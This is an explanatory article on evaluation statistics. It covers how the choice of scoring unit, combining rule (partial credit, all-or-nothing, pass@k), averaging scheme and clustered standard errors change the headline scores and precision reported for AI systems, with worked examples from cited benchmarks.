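# How the unit of scoring changes reported AI performance

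## What gets counted when an AI system is scored

Developers, researchers and governments test AI systems by giving them tasks, marking the results and publishing a percentage. The scoring unit is whatever is counted to get that percentage. If a system answers 100 exam questions and gets 80 right, the unit is the question and the score is 80%. Much of what current systems produce is harder to divide into units. For example, a grader might check each of a system's long reports against fifteen requirements. The evaluator could then publish either the share of requirements met across all the reports or the share of reports that met all fifteen. These two figures can differ by forty points even though they come from the same marking.

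The granularity of a score is how finely the evaluator divides a performance into units. According to *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluators often report a single accuracy figure. People compare that figure, so the choice of granularity matters more than it would if they saw the score at every granularity.

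The problem comes up in capability tests, which measure whether a system can do a task such as answering a science question or fixing a software bug. It also comes up in red-teaming, where people or programs attack a system to make it do something it should refuse. Red-teamers usually report an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this name is misleading, because the rate normally counts the attacker's goals, such as getting help with a phishing website, and each goal may involve one attempt or several hundred. Tests of reward models have the same problem. A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score for quality, and developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Evaluators test a reward model by showing it responses they have already sorted into better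 and worse, then counting how often the better response gets the higher score.

### From response to headline

BusinessCaseBench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and its scoring follows a common pattern. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built it from 238 business-school cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. They turned the instructor's solution to each question into a checklist, producing 8,369 criteria for 615 questions, or about 14 per question. The system under test reads a case and a question and writes an open-ended answer, such as advice to a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote an excellent clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. A second AI model, the judge, then scores the answer 1 or 0 on each criterion. Each criterion is an item, meaning the smallest thing that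 receives its own score. In other evaluations the item is a single factual claim, one attempt at an attack, or a pair of responses.

A combining rule then turns the item scores into a score for the whole answer. An answer that meets 12 of 14 criteria gets 86% under partial credit but zero under all-or-nothing scoring. Red-teamers often use any-success scoring, which counts a goal as reached if at least one attempt worked. Finally, the evaluator averages the answer scores over the 615 questions and publishes the result.

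Patel and colleagues take the mean of the question scores, a group average in which a question with a short checklist counts as much as one with a long checklist. A pooled average would instead divide the number of criteria met across all questions by the total number of criteria, 8,369.

The difference can change who comes out ahead. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test reward models in six domains that range from 102 to 495 prompts, and their headline is the plain mean of the six domain scores. On that group average Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge, scores 79.5 and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts, which approximates the pooled average, gives about 80.4 for Gemini and 84.4 for Skywork. Gemini does better in the three smallest domains and Skywork in the three largest,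 so the weights decide the order. (The recalculation is approximate because the smallest domain, made up of questions with several right answers, has a more complicated score than the share correct. Leaving it out does not change the pooled order.)

Group averages also depend on how the groups are defined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability, gives a simple example: arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the models' answers stay the same.

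Interpreting any of these percentages also requires the chance baseline, the score that random guessing would get. A reward model that picks the better of two responses at random is right half the time. In most of *RewardBench 2*, it must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A score of 60% is ten points above chance when there are two choices and 35 points above it when there are four. Grouping questions also changes the baseline. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions gets half of them right on average, but has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

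### The same verdicts, counted differently

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks, each with five checks that its work must pass. The work passes 450 of the 500 checks, so the check-level score is 90%. The average partial credit per task is also 90%, because every task has the same number of checks.

The share of tasks that the system passed in full depends on something the 90% leaves out, which is where the 50 failures fell.

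| Where the 50 failed checks fall | Checks passed | Tasks passed in full | Tasks with at least one check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 50 tasks | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Two in each of 25 tasks | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| Five in each of 10 tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If 100 tasks have five checks each and 50 checks fail, between 50% and 90% of the tasks pass in full. The share is lowest when each failure is in a different task, and highest when all 50 are in the same ten tasks.

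Two systems can change rank depending on whether checks or tasks are counted. In a test with 500 checks across 100 tasks, a system whose 50 failed checks all fall in ten tasks passes 90% of checks and 90% of tasks. Another system that fails only 40 checks, each in a different task, passes 92% of checks but only 60% of tasks. The second system scores lower on tasks because, under all-or-nothing scoring, a single failed check fails the whole task, and further failures in that task don't lower the score again. The size of the difference depends on how failures cluster and how many checks each task contains.

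BusinessCaseBench provides a real counterpart, since Patel and colleagues report the same yes-or-no verdicts under both rules.

| Model | Partial credit | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash appears slightly weaker than Sonnet 4.6 in the middle column, where the gap is 6.8 points. In the right-hand column, the gap is 17.6 points. Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 swap places between the columns, but the differences are small and their confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so these results don't establish that either model is better.

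Reading the two columns together also shows how much the incomplete answers missed. Sonnet 4.6 gave complete answers to 49.6% of the questions. Its overall partial credit was 88.4%, so it must have averaged about 77% on the questions it answered incompletely. Those answers typically lacked a few things and were rarely worthless. Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often fairer for subjective questions, where many instructors would accept an answer that skips a point or two. They keep the stricter score as a conservative check on completeness.

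### Different questions, different verdicts

The two tables above group the same verdicts in different ways, so anyone who has the item scores can redo the arithmetic without running the system or the judge again. Often nobody outside the original team can do this, because the scores have been discarded. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should publish each item with its test conditions, the model's response and the score, and observes that they routinely discard this evidence once they have the aggregate.

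The unit of scoring can also change the verdicts themselves. If the grader of the 100 tasks never sees the five checks, the grader judges only whether the system did each task. A lenient grader may pass work that would have failed one check, and a strict one may reject work that would have passed all five. Because the evaluator has collected different data, the score could be above 90% or below 50%, outside the range that regrouping the original verdicts can produce.

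In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI judges mark the same answers against the same criteria, both one criterion at a time and with the whole checklist in a single request. The judges returned one verdict per criterion in both cases, but their measured accuracy differed.

An AI judge can return different verdicts on identical requests, so some changed verdicts don't come from how the question is asked. To measure this noise, the researchers sent the whole-checklist requests a second time for a tenth of the answers. When the question does make a difference, one plausible cause is the halo effect, long known from human raters, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion influences the marks on the others. For that reason, the researchers made judging one criterion at a time their main method. The paper's main conclusions about which judges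 to use held under both ways of asking.

Scoring a report in smaller pieces can make an AI judge more accurate. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of research agents, which are AI systems that look up information and write long reports on it. The researchers planted one known error in a copy of a report and counted the judge as correct if it gave the original a higher score. With a scoring rubric, GPT-5.4 was correct for 38.0% of the reports when it scored each report as a whole, and for 55.3% when it scored the report in chunks. Without a rubric, the gain was much smaller, from 32.0% to 34.8%. However, judges that read the whole text were better placed to notice that a report had drifted off its topic, which may not be apparent from any single passage.

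An aggregate score can stay almost the same even when individual verdicts change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. The instructions varied in criteria, format and framing rather than granularity, but the same point applies to granularity. Instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than plain reruns did, yet the aggregate score barely changed, which can happen when changes in one direction offset changes in the other. A setup that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and also dropped several other instructions, changed outcomes on 28.2 percentage points more prompts than reruns did, and the aggregate fell by 4.09 points. Patel and colleagues found something similar when they changed the judge. Three judge models ranked the three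 main systems in the same overall order, but agreed on the full order for only 35% of individual questions.

A fine-grained score and a coarse one may differ because of how the verdicts are combined, because the judge reaches different verdicts when asked a different question, or both. To separate these causes, an evaluator can combine the fine-grained verdicts into task scores, then ask the same judge the coarse question about the same answers. Any disagreement between the combined scores and the coarse verdicts, beyond what rerunning the same question would produce, comes from the change in question.

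### What the percentage estimates

The right scoring unit depends on the estimand, the real-world quantity a score is meant to estimate. In the 100-task example, the share of checks passed estimates how much of the required work gets done, while the share of tasks passed in full estimates how often a user receives something that needs no repair. A firm whose staff revise every draft might reasonably care about the check-level figure. A firm that sends the output straight to customers would want the task-level figure.

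Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example to explain the danger of comparing scores that measure different things. Suppose a trial compared the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year survival rate under the old one. The comparison would be invalid even if both numbers were accurate, and a larger trial would not help. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) extends the point to agents, AI systems that act through software tools. A single set of runs can be used to estimate success on the tasks tested, success on some other mix of tasks, or success weighed against cost, and a ranking on one of these is not a ranking on the others.

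Even after an evaluator chooses a unit, a percentage can mean two things. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is uncertain whether they differ across the wider population.

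The scoring unit can change the precision of a score without changing the score itself. Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks with five checks each, and all 50 failed checks fall in ten tasks. The system passes 90% of checks and 90% of tasks. An analyst who treats the 500 checks as independent will report a margin of error less than half as wide as one who counts 100 tasks. But the five checks in each task all pass or all fail together, so four of them add no information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that ignoring how related questions are grouped can make a score look much more precise than it is.

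## How the rule for combining items moves the headline

In the 100-task example, a system that passed 90% of its checks could have completed anywhere from 50% to 90% of its tasks. That range depends only on p, the share of all checks passed, and m, the number of checks in each task.

An all-or-nothing score always lies between max(0, 1 − m(1 − p)) and p. A share 1 − p of the checks fail, so each task has m(1 − p) failures on average. The score is lowest when every failure falls in a different task, which leaves a share 1 − m(1 − p) of the tasks complete, or none if that number is negative. The score can't exceed p because complete tasks pass all their checks, so if more than a share p of the tasks were complete, more than a share p of the checks would have passed. With 20 checks per task instead of five, a check-level score of 90% is compatible with any task-level score from 0% to 90%.

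To get one figure instead of a range, an analyst has to make an assumption about how failures are distributed across tasks. The usual assumption is that checks are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the others in the same task. If every check also has the same pass rate p, the all-or-nothing rate for tasks with m checks is p^m. At a 90% pass rate per check, that is 59% for five checks and 12% for 20.

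The share of tasks completed also depends on whether the five checks have equal pass rates. If four checks always pass and the fifth fails half the time, the average is still 90%, but the system completes only half the tasks.

### When checks pass and fail together

Checks on the same task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a customer's request, for example, will probably fail several of them. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

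The beta-binomial model converts that correlation into an all-or-nothing rate. In this model, each task has its own pass rate, perhaps 99% for one and 60% for another, and the checks within a task pass or fail independently at that rate. The pass rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and takes its shape from two parameters, α and β. The average pass rate is α/(α + β). *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1).

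For an average of 90% and a correlation of 0.2, α is 3.6 and β is 0.4. The first check passes with probability 3.6/4, or 90%. A pass is some evidence that the system handles this task well, so the second check passes with probability 4.6/5, or 92%. The next three probabilities are 93.3%, 94.3% and 95%. Multiplying all five gives a 69% chance of passing every check, ten points more than if the checks were independent.

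| Intraclass correlation | Complete tasks, 5 checks each | Complete tasks, 20 checks each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 59% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 69% |
| 1 (identical) | 90% | 90% |

Every row has the same check-level score of 90%. On long checklists, even a modest correlation between checks changes the result greatly, so p^m is a poor forecast there. BusinessCaseBench, the set of business-school cases with about 14 criteria per question, offers a rough test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4% partial credit. If it met each criterion independently, it would answer about 18% of the questions completely, but it answered 49.6% completely. An intraclass correlation a little above 0.2 would produce that figure if every checklist had exactly 14 criteria. The checklists vary in length, which explains some of the gap.

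Correlation of this kind reversed the ranking of the two systems compared earlier. The order can reverse even when the gap in failed checks is wider, as with these two models on 100 tasks of five checks:

| | Failed checks | Where they fall | Checks passed | Tasks complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 500 | One in each of 40 tasks | 92% | 60% |
| Model B | 60 of 500 | Five in each of 12 tasks | 88% | 88% |

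Model B fails 50% more checks than model A but completes 28 more tasks. These are the extreme arrangements of failures, but milder ones also reverse the models' ranking. Model A would complete about 66% of tasks if its failures were independent, while model B would complete about 75% if its failures had a correlation of 0.5.

### When one success is enough

Any-success scoring applies the all-or-nothing rule to failures, so a system that makes k tries at a task misses it only if every try fails. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, and the any-success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 50%, five tries give an any-success rate of 97%, while the chance that all five succeed is 3%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the usual names for these measures: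 pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

If k tries each succeed with probability p but aren't independent, the any-success rate can be anywhere from p to kp, capped at 100%. Positive correlation between tries lowers the any-success rate and raises the all-or-nothing rate. Both move towards p, because tries that always agree give the same result as a single try.

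The same arithmetic applies when the "success" is a defect. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested AI agents in conversation with a simulated customer, played by another AI model, and checked whether the customer had made things up. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customer's follow-up messages, but 9.8% of the conversations contained at least one flagged message. Conversations had about two follow-ups each, so independent flags would have put the second figure near 13%. Flagged messages tended to share a conversation, and the conversations varied in length, which also lowers the figure. (Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flags, so both rates are probably too high.)

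The main experiment in that paper shows how much scores can differ between rules applied to the same data. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. An attempt passed only if it met every check on the final state of the database, so an all-or-nothing rule had already combined the checks into one result per attempt before the attempts were combined. The percentages below come from the published counts of tasks that a model passed on every attempt and tasks that it passed on none.

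| Model | Average over attempts | All 20 attempts succeed | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by much less than the margin of error. But Astra leads by 32 points if a task counts as passed only when all 20 attempts succeed, and Kimi leads by 23 points if one success is enough. Astra had the same outcome on all 20 attempts for three quarters of the tasks (231 always passed and 147 always failed), while Kimi did so for only a fifth. If each of Astra's attempts had independently had a 58.3% chance of passing, it would have passed all 20 on about one task in 50,000.

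Even the all-20 rate depends on how the evaluator estimates it. Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts earns 0.36 instead of zero. They report 46.9% for Astra and 17.6% for Kimi, slightly more than the strict counts. They chose this biased estimate because the strict one gives zero to every task with at least one failure, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks.

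The rule also affects how far apart models appear. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that require long chains of dependent calls to other software. The average scores spanned 20.5 points. When a task counted as solved if any of the five runs passed, scores spanned about seven points, from 85.4% to 92.3%. When all five runs had to pass, scores spanned about 44 points, from 42.2% to 86.1%. The paper treats the last measure as the relevant one because an agent that changes real records can't retry without consequences.

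Retries are more useful when there is a way to identify the good attempt, such as a test suite for some code. Bay and Yearick argue that such checkers are rare and that a deployed system usually has to commit to one answer. In that case, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds measures what the system can produce, but users will often receive something worse.

Stricter rules may not always favour larger models. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the all-five score was 26.3 points below the average for the small model gpt-5.4-mini, and 1.8 to 3.8 points below it for the leading models. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The two findings may be compatible, since a model that fails the same tasks every time is also consistent.

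### Why extra attempts add less than the formula predicts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k works for one task with a fixed success rate. It gives the wrong result when p is a benchmark's average success rate, because some tasks are harder than others.

Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Applied to that average, the formula gives an 88% success rate within five tries. The actual rate is 75%, because five tries solve nearly all of the easy tasks but only 67% of the hard ones. Most of the extra tries on easy tasks are wasted, since the first or second has usually succeeded, while about a third of the hard tasks need more than five.

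The error is always an overestimate. Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on the true rate, which reaches that limit only if every task has the same success rate. For a given average, the more the tasks vary in difficulty, the further the true rate falls below the limit.

Unequal difficulty also explains most of the correlation between attempts. Bay and Yearick analysed logs of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models on school and competition mathematics, and found intraclass correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. These attempts were independent draws, and look correlated when pooled only because two attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. In a separate log of repeated sessions with a smaller Llama model, the correlation remaining after allowing for difficulty was about 0.0007.

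The beta-binomial model gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The smaller of the two Llama 3 models solved 27% of the competition problems per attempt, with a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same problem. The independence formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems, whereas the beta-binomial model predicts 59%. The beta distribution is only an approximation. At 10,000 attempts it predicts about 94%, but the Llama model solved 98%.

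Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow growth to problems with success rates close to zero. On each single problem, the chance of having failed every attempt fell exponentially, by a constant factor with each new attempt, as the formula requires. The benchmark average improved only as a power law, with its shortfall after k attempts shrinking in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. After many attempts the easier problems are all solved, and the remaining shortfall comes from the hardest ones. The researchers prove that a power law appears exactly when these problems are common enough that the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law from the same assumption about hard problems.

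If attempts were independent, every two or three more by the Llama model above would halve the share of unsolved problems. Under the beta-binomial model with the same average, each halving eventually takes about eleven times as many attempts as the one before. If the Llama model can't solve some problems at all, its any-success rate levels off below 100% however many attempts it makes.

An average single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to forecast an any-success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a chatbot's responses more random, the average success of an attack barely changed for most settings, but the any-success rate rose as more prompts' success rates rose above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting the whole distribution of single-attempt rates and forecasting from that. In their simulations, this method estimated the constant b with about a tenth of the relative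 error of fitting a line to the averages.

### Pooled and group averages

Averaging also needs a rule when tasks have different numbers of checks. Suppose a system passes every check on ten tasks with two checks each, and half the checks on each of two tasks with 40 checks. It passes 60 of 100 checks, so the pooled average is 60%. The group average is about 92%, because ten tasks score 100% and only two score 50%.

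A second system might pass one of the two checks in every short task and all the checks in both long ones, giving it a pooled average of 90% and a group average of 58%. The first system is clearly ahead on the group average but well behind on the pooled one.

The pooled average minus the group average equals the covariance between task size and task score divided by the average task size. The covariance is positive if larger tasks tend to score higher and negative if they tend to score lower. For the first system, the covariance is about −2.64 and the average task has 8.33 checks, so the pooled average is about 32 points lower than the group average. The two averages are equal when all tasks are the same size or when size and score are uncorrelated.

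The pooled rate and the plain mean of group rates can be close even when the groups differ greatly in size. In Li and colleagues' audit of simulated customers, the 15 groups of conversations ranged from 512 to 2,762 messages. The pooled rate of flagged messages was 6.3%, and the plain mean of the 15 group rates works out to 6.4%.

### How grouping changes apparent progress

Suppose a new model halves the error rate per step, from 2% to 1%, on tasks of 50 independent steps. The average step score rises from 98% to 99%, while the share of tasks completed without a mistake rises from 36% (0.98^50) to 61% (0.99^50).

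*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) relates accuracy on each step to the length of task a system can complete. If steps are independent and equally hard, and one mistake ruins the task, a system with per-step accuracy p completes tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Progress on benchmarks of short tasks can therefore seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

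The same researchers found that accuracy per step isn't constant in practice. They gave models a list of words with numerical values and asked them to keep a running total, so that each step was trivial. Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but fewer than half its runs were free of mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer, and fell further when the conversation contained the model's own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this further drop.

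An all-or-nothing score depends on how accurate each step is when all earlier steps were right. A drop in accuracy after the first error doesn't lower the score, because the run has already failed. A step-level average that includes runs with earlier errors will therefore understate the accuracy that determines the score.

At the lower end of the scale, all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress. Raising the pass rate per step from 60% to 80% leaves the score on 50-step tasks at practically zero. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this effect to explain claims that abilities appeared suddenly in larger language models. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when an answer counted only if every digit was right. Rescoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the small chunks of text a model produces, showed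 smooth improvement with size. Small test sets added to the impression of a jump, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will score zero on 100 questions about 60% of the time. With more questions, the researchers found that even the small models did better than chance.

Partial credit isn't always the fairer measure, though. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that answering 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. A nearly correct string of digits has little value to someone who needs the sum, so the sudden rise in correct answers is a real change in what the model can do for them. The smooth curve from partial credit is more useful for predicting when that rise will come.

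### How grouping changes the chance baseline

The same formulas apply to random guessing. If each guess is right with probability g, the expected score is g when answers are averaged, g^m when all m answers must be right, and 1 − (1 − g)^k when one right answer in k tries is enough. On true-or-false questions, guessing averages 87.5% with three tries under any-success scoring, so a system that scores 87% has done no better than guessing.

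These baselines assume independent guesses, and a system that follows a fixed rule can score higher or lower. A system that answers "true" to everything gets half of a balanced test right. If the evaluator groups the statements in pairs, one true and one false, and requires both answers to be right, that system scores zero, while coin-flipping scores 25% on average.

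## Clustered standard errors and effective sample size

The scoring unit affects both the reported score and its apparent precision. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. For n independent items, it equals the standard deviation of the item scores (a measure of how widely they vary) divided by √n. When each item either passes or fails and a share p pass, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n).

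A system that passes 90% of 500 checks therefore has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new checks, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value.

The pass-or-fail formula doesn't suit partial credit. Miller points out that Meta used it for every score in its report on the Llama 3 models, including fractional scores. Fractional scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average, so the intervals for those scores tended to be too wide. On the report's reading tests, however, the intervals were probably too narrow, because the formula also assumes that items are independent.

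Splitting each of the 500 checks into four that always agree, for example, would halve the calculated standard error without adding any information.

### The clustered standard error

Items whose scores tend to move together form a cluster. The five checks on one task are a cluster, and so are attack prompts that share a template, or the verdicts of several AI judges on one answer. Miller corrects for clusters with a formula from the social sciences. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average over all n items, then

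clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over every pair of different items in the same cluster, counting each pair twice (once in each order).

Each bracket is how far one item's score is above or below the average. The product of two brackets is positive when both items are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. The formula leaves out pairs from different clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent.

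In the 100-task example, with five checks per task and a 90% pass rate, a failed check is 0.9 below the average and a passed check is 0.1 above it. Each pair of checks in the same task adds the product of their deviations to the sum, which is 0.81 for two failures, 0.01 for two passes, and −0.09 for a pass and a failure. Each task has 20 ordered pairs, so if all 50 failures fall in ten tasks, each of those tasks contributes 16.2 and each of the other 90 contributes 0.2. The total is 180, and dividing it by 500² gives 0.00072. Adding the ordinary term, 0.00018, gives 0.0009, and the square root of that is 0.03, or 3.0 percentage points. This equals the standard error for 100 independent items because the five checks in each task always agree.

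| Where the 50 failed checks fall | Check score: ordinary standard error | Check score: clustered standard error | Tasks passed in full | Standard error of the task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 50 tasks | 1.3 | 1.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Two in each of 25 tasks | 1.3 | 1.7 | 75% | 4.3 |
| Five in each of 10 tasks | 1.3 | 3.0 | 90% | 3.0 |

In the top row, the clustered standard error is smaller than the ordinary one because the failures are spread more evenly across tasks than chance would produce. Usually, though, some tasks are harder than others, so failures concentrate in those tasks, which tends to make the clustered standard error larger.

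The table also shows that finer scoring can bring a real gain in precision. Unless the checks in a task always agree, the check score has a smaller standard error than the task score. The smaller error doesn't necessarily make it easier to separate systems, because the gaps between systems can also shrink when an evaluator counts checks.

When all clusters are the same size, the analyst can instead average the checks within each task and apply the ordinary standard error formula to the 100 task averages. This gives the same result, apart from a negligible correction for the number of tasks.

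### Design effect and effective sample size

The formula becomes simpler if every cluster has m items and every pair of items within a cluster has the same correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. Let σ² be the variance of a single item's score, meaning its standard deviation squared. The total score of a cluster then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², with one term for the m items and one for the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Independent items would give only mσ². The ratio of the two is

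design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally precise. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, trace the design effect to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Economists know the same expression as the Moulton factor.

With five checks per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 500 checks give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.3. The 95% interval widens to between 85.4% and 94.6%.

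Adding more checks to the same 100 tasks hardly helps:

| Checks per task | Total checks | Effective sample size | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 190 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The effective sample size for k tasks stays below k/ρ, which is 200 here, however many checks each task has. Going from five checks per task to 20 adds 1,500 checks but only about 24 effective ones. Doubling the number of tasks, with five checks each, adds 500 checks and 167 effective ones. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 for every number of checks. If the extra checks are near-duplicates of existing ones, the correlation will rise and the gain will be smaller.

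Even a weak correlation within clusters can matter when the clusters are large. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, stress that the error from ignoring clusters grows with their size. At a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.2 for clusters of five items and almost 6 for clusters of 100.

### Measured effects on benchmarks

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has school math problems, each translated into several languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

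| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

(Miller's paper also compares two models called Galleon and Dreadnought. Those models and their scores are fictional.)

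DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its clustered standard error is 2.6 times as large. This is partly because scores on individual DROP questions vary more, and partly because of clustering, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. If clusters within each test were equal in size, the ratios of clustered to unclustered standard errors would imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. At 0.54, the 588 DROP passages could never give more precision than about 1,090 independent questions, so writing more questions on the same passages would add almost no precision.

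Clustering can be stronger when a program generates the questions. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *DiagnosticIQ* from 118 rules that engineers had written for industrial equipment, each linking sensor readings to possible faults and repairs. A program turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 5,180 ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule. For those questions, the researchers report an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 and a design effect of about 40, which reduces the effective sample size to about 130. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

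Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals directly from each model's accuracy on each rule. These averaged ±4.1 points, compared with ±1.3 when the researchers treated questions as independent. Squaring the ratio of the two widths gives a design effect of about 10, which implies an effective sample size of about 500 questions and an intraclass correlation of a little over 0.2.

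Other results in the paper also fit the lower correlation. At 0.9, a model would get nearly all the questions right on some rules and nearly all wrong on the rest, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model had accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules averaged 0.22, whereas a correlation of 0.9 would make it about 0.4 for a model with 75% accuracy. The 0.9 may instead measure how reliably 44 questions establish a model's average on a rule, which rises with the number of questions. The researchers describe the ±7.5 as a looser bound. Even at the lower correlation, the effective sample size is 500 questions, a tenth of the apparent number.

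### Repeated answers to the same question

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Evaluators often ask each question several times and average the results. The answers to one question then form a cluster.

Miller divides the variance of the final score into two parts. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

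where x is a model's success rate on a question, Var(x) is how much that rate varies between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single answer around its question's rate. Asking more times reduces only the second part.

Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The design effect leads to the same limit. Two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3, so the effective sample size for n questions stays below 3n, however many answers are collected.

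In the mathematics logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.41 to 0.61. This means that 10,000 attempts at one problem estimate average performance on problems of that kind only about as precisely as one attempt at each of two different problems.

In the business-task test, each model attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of its 10,140 attempts, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points if the attempts are treated as independent. But Astra had the same outcome on all 20 attempts for three quarters of the tasks, and this alone implies a standard error of at least 1.9 points when calculated from the task averages.

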